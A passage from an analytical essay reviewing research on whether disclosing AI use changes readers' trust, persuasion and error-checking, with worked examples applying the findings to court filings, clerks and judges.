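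The penalty looks smaller for factual writing. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed 1,970 people the same human-written health news article, and some also saw a line stating that AI tools had assisted. Those readers rated its trustworthiness, quality and other features less than 0.15 points lower on a seven-point scale than the others did. The experiment used only one article, so the penalty might be larger or smaller for other articles.

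Expert readers may not rate a text lower when AI involvement is disclosed. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to rate summaries of research papers. Each paper had one summary by its authors, one by a language model, and one that the model had edited from the authors' text. Some participants knew the source of each summary, and the rest had to guess, which they did badly. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) report in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* that the informed readers rated all three kinds higher than the guessers did, and most often preferred the edited version. Perhaps not knowing made the guessers suspicious of every summary. The group was small and most participants reported a good understanding of language models, so the results are more relevant to peer review than to courts.

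### Trust in the person who used AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, found in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants that disclosing AI use reduced trust in people and organisations every time (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Disclosure also reduced trust among participants who often used AI themselves.

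Trust also fell when Schilke and Reimann tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output. Lawyers sign a statement close to the second one under certificates like Judge Wang's. A certificate may make a lawyer check more carefully, but these results give little reason to expect it to restore the reader's trust.

Akpinar and colleagues note that Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to lower perceived legitimacy, meaning that people doubt whether using AI was a proper way to do the job. If so, the drop might be smaller in a court that openly permits AI. The Federal Court of Canada permits it and promises to draw no adverse inference from a declaration of AI use. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a promise affects the people who read the filings.

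In *Hypothetical Courtroom* (2026), a student project presented at the University of Lynchburg in April, mock jurors read one of four versions of a trial of a psychopathic defendant, then judged his guilt, recommended a sentence and rated the expert witness. Their confidence in the expert fell significantly once they learned that the expert had used AI. The abstract omits the number of participants, the size of the drop and whether anyone changed a verdict. Participants also appear to have learned about the AI only after reading the case, so some may have lowered their rating simply because a researcher had drawn attention to a possible problem. The result is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

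### Arguments that persuade with or without a label

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured whether people changed their minds. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, from 0 to 100. Everyone then read a message in favour of the policy, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated their support again. One group saw the message labelled as the work of an expert AI model, another saw it labelled as the work of a human policy expert, and a third saw no label.

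Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 1.04 points less among readers of the AI label than among readers of the human label, and 0.11 points more than among people who saw no label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. About 92% of those who saw a label believed it, so these results weren't due to readers ignoring the labels. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) concludes that labels may not be enough on their own to deal with AI-generated information.

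The study rules out a large effect but not a small one. The researchers chose a sample big enough to detect a difference of about 3 points. If the AI label reduced persuasion by 6.2%, the average drop in the creative-writing experiments, the loss would be 0.6 points out of 9.74, too small for this study to detect. The uncertainty range for the AI label compared with no label runs from 1.73 points less persuasion to 1.96 points more, so the label might have removed up to about a fifth of the message's effect.

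The task was also not much like judging a case. The researchers deliberately chose topics on which few people had firm views, participants read only one side, and the label described the AI as an expert. In court, the billing company's lawyer would answer the pharmacist's brief and might well mention the chatbot. Older participants did react about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one. That could matter for judges, many of whom are older than the typical survey participant, but the result was only just statistically significant.

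Among people who saw no label, 31% assumed that AI had written the message, 39% assumed that a person had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label therefore only confirmed what many readers already suspected. As more people assume that AI helps with most documents, disclosing it may change their reactions less.

### Why trust can fall while persuasion doesn't

Rating an author and being persuaded by an argument are different tasks. Someone rating a lawyer may consider how much effort he put in, whether he took a shortcut and whether he did the job his client paid for, but to decide whether his argument is right, they can look at the reasons on the page. The judge could read the disclosure on the pharmacist's brief and think less of her lawyer, then look up the three cases he cites and rule in her favour because they support her.

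She can't do the same with the accountant's report. Unless someone gives her the 60,000 insurance claims and time to sort them, she has to rely partly on his word, and anything that lowers her trust in him will probably lower the weight she gives his evidence. The disclosure penalty should therefore matter most for testimony and factual claims that the reviewer can't easily check. The Czech results fit this, since participants could compare the documents with the civil code's section on acknowledging a debt, and the label drew no complaints on that point.

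That can't be the whole explanation, because the Americans in the study by Gallegos and colleagues also rated the message's accuracy, and the label made no difference to those ratings either. Another reason may be that nobody in that study had done anything questionable. The label presented the AI as the author, whereas Schilke and Reimann's participants judged a person who had used AI for work they may have expected the person to do. A lawyer who discloses AI use is in that person's position. The judge may hold the AI use against him personally, and that could affect how she treats his excuses for a late filing or his word about a phone call with the other side, even if it doesn't affect her reading of the law.

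People may also rate something lower without acting on it. In one of the creative-writing experiments, 864 participants could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece by the same kind of author. Those who believed the author was an AI were not significantly less willing to do so. Ratings fell clearly in that experiment only when the researchers gave the AI a name and a face, so the experiment is a limited test of this.

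No published experiment appears to have tested sitting judges, many of whom know AI tools well. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey in which more than 60% of 112 federal judges had used AI in their judicial work, and about 22% used it weekly or daily. Familiarity might make judges more relaxed about disclosure, although it did not remove the penalty in the Arizona experiments. A useful experiment would give judges identical motions, add a disclosure to half of the motions, and compare both the rulings and the judges' opinions of the lawyers. If only the opinions differed, the penalty would fall on lawyers and largely spare their clients.

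### When the reviewer is an AI

In the Northwestern survey, 15.5% of the judges used AI to review documents, so an AI may read a disclosure before the judge does. Cheong and colleagues tested two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same health article. Both lowered their ratings when the article disclosed AI assistance, by 0.11 and 0.13 points on the seven-point scale. Unlike the human readers, the models also favored some authors when there was no disclosure. GPT-4o-mini gave higher ratings when the author appeared to be Black, and Qwen did so when the author appeared to be a woman. Both preferences largely disappeared once the article disclosed AI use, so disclosure lowered ratings more for some authors than for others.

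Newer models react less to disclosed AI assistance. Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations, which now requires every paper to include a section on AI use. They changed only that section and had six AI reviewers, including models from Anthropic and Google, rate the papers from 0 to 10, collecting 23,652 reviews in total.

| What the section disclosed | Change in rating, compared with a statement of no AI use |
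|---|---|
| Help with writing, code or research | Between −0.07 and +0.13, none significant |
| An AI agent planned and ran the experiments and drafted the paper, and the authors reviewed each step | Significantly lower for three of the six reviewers, by up to 0.48 |
| AI did everything | Lower for every reviewer, by 0.22 to 4.12 |

The AI reviewers were more forgiving of AI assistance than the human readers of the prize-winning stories, who marked it down as heavily as AI authorship. The pharmacist's lawyer rewrote perhaps half of the chatbot's draft and looked up the cases, so the chatbot's role would count as assistance. But the AI reviewers were judging research papers, and the same models might react differently to a legal brief.

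The researchers used only one wording for each level of AI use, which makes the penalty for full AI authorship hard to interpret. The full-authorship statement was the only statement of AI use that didn't end with the authors taking responsibility for the content. Some reviewers may have objected to that omission rather than to the AI. If so, a certification like those courts require might reassure an AI reviewer more than it reassured Schilke and Reimann's human participants. Comparing versions of the statement with and without the missing sentence would test this.

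Leysen and colleagues also simulated the effect on decisions at a conference that accepted the best-rated 27.4% of papers. They added a disclosure to one accepted paper at a time, stating that an AI agent had done most of the work. Some papers would have been rejected on a second reading anyway, because the AI reviewers were not fully consistent. For reviewers with a significant penalty, the disclosure caused a further 8 to 18 of every 100 accepted papers to be rejected.

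One of the reviewers, a decision model called Jev, can also give an average rating that falls between the levels on the form. On that finer scale, disclosure caused a further 77 out of 100 papers to fail, even though it lowered ratings by only 0.44 points on average, because many accepted papers sat just above the cut-off. The effect of a small penalty thus depends on how close the decision is. If a judge trusts one side's expert slightly less, that could change the result when the evidence is evenly balanced but would make no difference when it is one-sided.

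### What a uniform discount costs

The loss of trust from disclosing AI use doesn't generally seem to fall mostly on bad work, though it could still be worth having if it did. Longoni and colleagues found in a 2022 paper, summarised in Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma*, that people believed news headlines less when a label credited them to AI, whether the headlines were true or false.

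Suppose a reviewer normally accepts 80% of accurate claims and 50% of false ones, and an AI disclosure lowers both figures by 10 points. If 10 of every 100 claims in filings that disclose AI use are false, she now accepts 4 false claims instead of 5, but only 63 accurate ones instead of 72. The discount prevents one mistake and causes nine, so it improves her decisions only if accepting a false claim does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting an accurate one. If half of the claims were false, the discount would prevent as many mistakes as it caused. Filers who disclose are probably more careful than average, so the share of false claims in their filings may well be low.

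Leysen and colleagues go further and call any discount for disclosure alone a bias, because a reviewer with doubts should examine the work. This seems too strict. If experiments run by AI agents contain more errors and the reviewer can't check the data, a modest discount is reasonable. But the size of the penalty in these studies seems to depend on readers' feelings about AI, not on how often the AI is wrong. For example, readers marked down stories that had won competitions.

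Some reviewers may penalize AI use only in weak work. Leysen and colleagues cite research by Sharma, Joachims and Dean on real peer review, in which human reviewers gave weak papers lower ratings when the papers contained text that a detector attributed to AI, but did not mark down strong papers. That selectivity would be useful, but the reviewers weren't responding to a disclosure, and they may have noticed poor writing that happened to come from AI.

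The penalty also falls only on filers who disclose. If both the pharmacist and the billing company disclosed AI use, a judge who discounted both sides equally might reach the same result as if neither had. But almost nobody discloses in the Federal Court of Canada, so a filer who does is likely to face an opponent who used AI without disclosing it.

Schilke and Reimann found that people are trusted even less when someone else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. This gives filers a reason to disclose only if they expect to be found out. Suppose disclosure lowers a judge's trust in a lawyer by 18% and exposure would lower it by 30%. Leaving aside any fine, the lawyer loses less trust on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. For a lawyer who checks every citation, the chance is far lower than that.

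Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could require an AI disclosure statement but not show it to the reviewer. A court could do the same by having its registry collect declarations and keep them from the judge. Courts would still learn how people use AI, which the Federal Court of Australia wants, and honest filers would avoid the penalty for disclosing. But the judge and her clerk would lose any warning that might lead them to check the filing more closely.

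## Whether disclosure makes reviewers check more and catch more errors

A warning about AI improves a judge's decision only if she or her clerk then checks more, or in better places, and finds errors they would otherwise have missed. Researchers have mostly measured one of these steps at a time, and have studied news readers, programmers and teachers, not judges.

### News readers who looked up the source

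Disclosure increased checking in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*. Participants read short news articles, all produced with some help from ChatGPT, in three sessions. The articles in the first session carried no disclosure. In the other two, half the readers saw one line about AI above each article. The rest saw a paragraph explaining what the AI had done, with an assurance that a human had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors. After each article, readers could spend a token, from what they believed was a limited supply, to reveal the news story behind it.

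Readers spent a token on 31% of the articles without a disclosure, 42% of those with a one-line disclosure and 46% of those with a paragraph-long one. The longer disclosure also lowered trust in the lifestyle articles, and readers chose to subscribe to the outlet after 28% of the sessions that used it, compared with 50% of the sessions without disclosure. A court might accept less trust in return for more checking, since checking matters more to it.

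The evidence for it is thin, though. The increases in checking were statistically significant only for some types of article. The articles without a disclosure always came first, so the order may explain some of the rise, and eight readers said they had used a token because they had reached the last article. In interviews, 22 readers gave interest in the topic as a reason for checking, and only four gave the use of AI. The token revealed only a logo and a headline, which would rarely expose a mistake, and the researchers did not test whether readers found any.

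The study also excluded 6 of its 40 recruits because they had missed or skipped a disclosure they were told to read. A clerk with many filings to review could easily miss or skip one too.

### Programmers who looked longer

Code review is closer to a clerk's work, because a colleague reads new code before it goes into a program, comments on problems, and approves it or sends it back. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated, so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without.

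Reviewers looked at labelled code for up to 60% longer. The 60% increase was for a 25-line passage, where the label added about 15 seconds. For very short passages, the label made no real difference. Reviewers' eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length with or without a label. Shorter jumps usually go with closer reading, so reviewers apparently didn't read the labelled code more closely, although many said they had.

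The extra time might still help, since Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which reviewers who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. The files in their own study contained planted faults, but they did not count how many each reviewer found.

The label also contained the prompt, and 14 of the 32 reviewers used it. Some compared the prompt with the code to check whether the AI had done what its user asked, which they could not have done with only the words "AI-generated". The trustee's lawyer in *Weber* needed the expert's Copilot prompt for much the same reason.

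Twelve reviewers looked for different faults once they saw the AI label, depending on what they thought of AI. Those who trusted it expected sound logic and checked the style, while those who distrusted it checked the logic. A judge who associates chatbots mainly with made-up cases might likewise look up every citation in a brief but miss a misstated fact.

A much larger experiment found that disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how many comments engineers left on code or how they rated it. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, collected 1,788 reviews from 447 Microsoft engineers, mostly of code with planted bugs. A short message beside the code disclosed whether its author had used AI. Almost all the engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves, so they may not have seen the message as a warning.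 Some may not have noticed it. The number of comments is also only a rough measure of checking, because two reviewers can each leave three comments and find different bugs.

Khojah and colleagues highlighted the exact lines, while the Microsoft engineers saw a general statement about the author. That may explain part of the difference between the two experiments' results. If so, the Federal Court of Canada's request for paragraph numbers is a better design than a statement on the first page.

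More checking also takes time that reviewers may not have. In the practitioners' comments collected in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), sceptical reviewers examine AI code in more depth and find more problems, but they work more slowly, and their teams have no more reviewers than before. The comments are opinions rather than measurements, but clerks' time is limited too.

### Teachers, auditors and a mistaken score

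The most direct evidence on whether professionals correct errors comes from Greece, and it is discouraging. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, along with a list marking each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, and asked what grade it deserved. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was either too harsh or too generous. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI system.

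Teachers corrected overly generous grades about equally well under both labels, but when a grade was too harsh, those who believed that AI had given it ended up further from the fair grade. The reported difference is 22%, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. The plain averages were 1.39 points from the fair grade under the human label and 1.59 under the AI label, a difference of about 14%, so the effect may be smaller than 22%.

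Teachers generally rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one, yet they left more of its harsh mistake uncorrected. So thinking less of a source doesn't guarantee that people will correct its mistakes better. The official who suspended the pharmacist was in a similar position, with a score that counted against the pharmacist and a letter explaining why the score might be wrong.

The experiment compared an AI label with a human one, but courts usually choose between an AI label and no label. The teachers were also grading an imaginary student and only had to count the correct answers, so the experiment tested their willingness to correct a visible error but didn't test their skill at finding hidden ones.

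Auditors seem to do better when they know how a tool works. In an experiment described by NC State (2025), a data test flagged a possible fraud, and auditors who had inherited the test from someone else followed up less sceptically than those who had developed it themselves. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* adds that 34% of those who received a memo on how the test was built wanted more work done, well above the share among auditors who got little explanation but below that of auditors who had built the test.

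This wasn't an experiment on AI labels, but judges nearly always see results from software that someone else set up. A page explaining how the agency built its fraud score would probably help the judge more than being told that software produced it.

The emphasis of the explanation also matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants sorted images of tissue samples into healthy and diseased with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. They followed fewer of its wrong suggestions when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. In a third experiment, though, people with both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who sorted the samples without AI.

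The pharmacist's accountant could apply the first result at no cost by writing that the model miscoded 8 of the 400 claims he checked, instead of calling it 98% accurate.

### Watching the footage

In the experiment by Spearing and colleagues, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read either an accurate AI-generated police report of it or one with false details. The false details impaired people's memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

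The researchers tried two safeguards, asking people to look for errors in the report and showing them the body-camera footage. The published paper describes both as largely effective. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, a conference abstract by the same team (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), calls the protection partial.

Both safeguards were tasks rather than labels disclosing AI use. Neither abstract mentions whether participants knew that AI had written the report. If they did, knowing was not enough to protect them, and if they didn't, the experiment can't show what effect a label would have had.

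Looking for errors may also have worked better here than it would in court, because these participants had read an accurate account the day before and could compare the report with it. A judge setting bail after the fight outside the bar has only the report, and she would have no reason to suspect that the bystander had said "I think he had a knife or something". In the Carnegie Mellon exercise, even experienced officers who were correcting reports missed many of the planted mistakes.

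The footage would settle what the bystander said, so a rule could require prosecutors to watch the relevant footage before relying on a report labeled as AI-assisted. California's label makes such a rule possible by identifying these reports, but the law doesn't require anyone to watch the footage.

### Lessons from disclosed conflicts of interest

Psychologists studied disclosure before chatbots existed, mostly through advisers who profit from their advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. People told of this did not discount the advice enough, and disclosure could lead advisers to exaggerate more.

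Suppose the jar holds $20. An adviser who keeps his interest secret suggests $24, and the estimator believes him. If he has to disclose it, he suggests $28, and she takes off $2 because she trusts him less. Her estimate is then $26, which is further from the true amount than the $24 she would have given without the disclosure.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may inflate their advice because they expect it to be discounted, and they may feel that having given fair warning entitles them to exaggerate.

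Later results are mixed. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) note that disclosure helps in some experiments, and that feedback, sanctions and social norms may reduce the harm outside the laboratory. They remain doubtful because disclosure tends to work best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse.

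Reviewers would probably also discount too little for AI involvement. A judge who reads "AI helped to prepare this report" can't work out from that how much to adjust a figure, or even in which direction, because an AI's mistakes can favour either side, whereas an adviser paid for high estimates errs upwards. Courts are better placed in other ways. A clerk can look up a case, while the people guessing at the jar couldn't count the coins, and a lawyer who exaggerates risks a fine.

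The greater worry is that a lawyer who has disclosed his use of a chatbot may feel he has warned the court and so check his citations less carefully. The Civil Justice Council fears something similar when filers name the tool. Nobody seems to have measured whether disclosing AI use has this effect. A signed certification that a person has checked the work might prevent it.

### Twenty checks for a hundred documents

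Disclosure might help a reviewer catch more errors by showing her where to look, even if she can't check any more than she does now. Suppose a clerk receives 100 documents and has time to check 20. AI helped with 20 of the 100, and 10% of those contain an error, compared with 2% of the other 80. On average, there are 2 errors among the AI-assisted documents and 1.6 among the rest.

If she checks 20 documents at random, she catches on average a fifth of the 3.6 errors, or 0.72. If she checks the 20 that disclose AI use, she catches 2, nearly three times as many for the same amount of work.

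Suppose that AI helped with 75 of the documents. Those 75 contain 7.5 errors and the rest contain 0.5, so 20 random checks catch 1.6. If she checks only documents with the label, she still catches 2, because she has time to check only 20 of the 75. The advantage of using the label shrinks from 178% to 25%, and it would vanish if AI helped with every document.

This assumes that everyone who used AI discloses it, that each document takes equally long to check, that the clerk finds every error in the documents she checks, and that the duty to disclose doesn't change how many errors filers make. The fivefold difference in error rates is invented. If AI-assisted documents had the same error rate as the others, the label would not help the clerk choose which to check, and if they had a lower one, it would lead her to check the documents with fewer errors.

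The next table relaxes the assumption about honesty and adds a more informative label.

| Documents with AI, out of 100 | Who discloses, and what | Errors caught at random | Errors caught using the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Everyone, AI use only | 0.72 | 2.00 |
| 75 | Everyone, AI use only | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 20 | Half, no more careful than the others | 0.72 | 1.29 |
| 20 | Half, with errors in 2% of their documents and 18% of the silent ones | 0.72 | 0.58 |
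| 75 | Everyone, including what the AI did | 1.60 | 4.75 |

In the fourth row, the clerk catches fewer errors with the label than she would by checking at random, because she spends half her checks on the ten filers who disclosed, and they were the careful ones. The Federal Court of Canada received four declarations in almost 28,000 filings, so using them to choose which filings to check can't help or hurt much there.

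The last row shows a case in which AI supplied facts or sources in 15 of the 75 documents, and 30% of those 15 contain an error. In the other 60, AI only polished the wording or helped in some other minor way, and 5% contain an error. The clerk checks all 15 and has 5 checks left. As AI use spreads, disclosing what AI did can remain useful even though disclosing only that it was used becomes less informative.

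Disclosure can increase both the number of errors the clerk catches and the number that get past her. With 75 AI-assisted documents and random checks, 6.4 of the 8 errors get through. Suppose disclosure makes filers feel free to be careless, and the error rate in their AI-assisted documents rises from 10% to 15%. The clerk now catches 3 errors, almost twice as many as before, but 8.75 get through. If the duty to disclose instead made filers more careful and the rate fell to 6%, she would catch only 1.2 errors and 3.8 would get through. A court that judged its rule by the number of errors its clerks found would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases.

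A court could test much of this cheaply by giving clerks the same set of briefs with planted errors, including invented cases, misquotations and misstated facts. A random third of the clerks would see no disclosure, a third would see a bare statement that AI was used, and a third would see the AI-written passages marked, along with the prompts. The court would count the errors each group found in the same number of hours. No published study appears to have done this with court filings.

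### When judges check everything

Some judges now check filings more closely even when no one has disclosed AI use. Willie Epps, a federal judge in Missouri, told a panel at the 2026 summit of Everlaw, a litigation software company, that he and his staff now read filings "with a critical eye, even from the top law firms". According to Pemberton (2026), in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, they check that the cited cases exist and support the argument. Epps also reviews his own clerks' drafts much more critically now that they use AI.

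Judge Debra McLaughlin describes a similar change in Thomson Reuters' *How courts are responding to AI reliability concerns*. People without lawyers used to file handwritten motions with few citations. Many now file polished documents with confident but incorrect citations, and courts spend more time checking every one.

If a judge looks up every cited case anyway, disclosure adds nothing to that check. It doesn't save her time either, because she can't safely skip checking a filing that discloses no AI. Dealing with fake citations takes time from a judge's other work. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that after Magistrate Judge Lee Dunst found that five cases cited in a motion did not exist, he had to study how other courts punish such conduct instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure".

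Software could do much of this checking. Walter (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, proposes that filers submit the cases they cite along with the filing, so that a program can check them before the judge sees them. This would catch an invented case whether or not the lawyer disclosed AI use, and whether the error came from a chatbot or an associate. It seems a better solution than disclosure to the problem that began with *Mata*.

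But invented cases are becoming a smaller part of that problem. The Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A program with the full text of each case could find a false quotation fairly easily. It is harder to check whether a cited case supports the argument, and when that is a close question, a judge would want to read the cited case herself.

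Disclosure could still help her decide which cases to read. In the earlier example of 100 documents, 20 of them AI-assisted, suppose that a quick check catches 30% of the errors and a thorough check catches 90%. The clerk checks all 100 quickly and has time to examine 20 thoroughly. She catches about 1.5 errors in total if she chooses those 20 at random, and about 2.3 if she chooses the ones that disclose AI use. With 75 AI-assisted documents, the totals are 3.4 and 3.6, so here too a bare label loses most of its value as AI use spreads.

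The opposing lawyer can also check a brief, and has a client paying for the work. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the judges asked the opposing lawyer why he had not raised the false citations that filled a brief. One judge said that any lawyer reading and answering the brief would have to notice that something was wrong. That lawyer shouldn't have needed a disclosure, which weakens the argument that opponents need one to check citations.

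The case for a disclosure rule is stronger for evidence than for case citations, because no court can check all the evidence. Judge Epps's staff could look up every case in the pharmacist's brief in an afternoon, but they could not recode 60,000 insurance claims.
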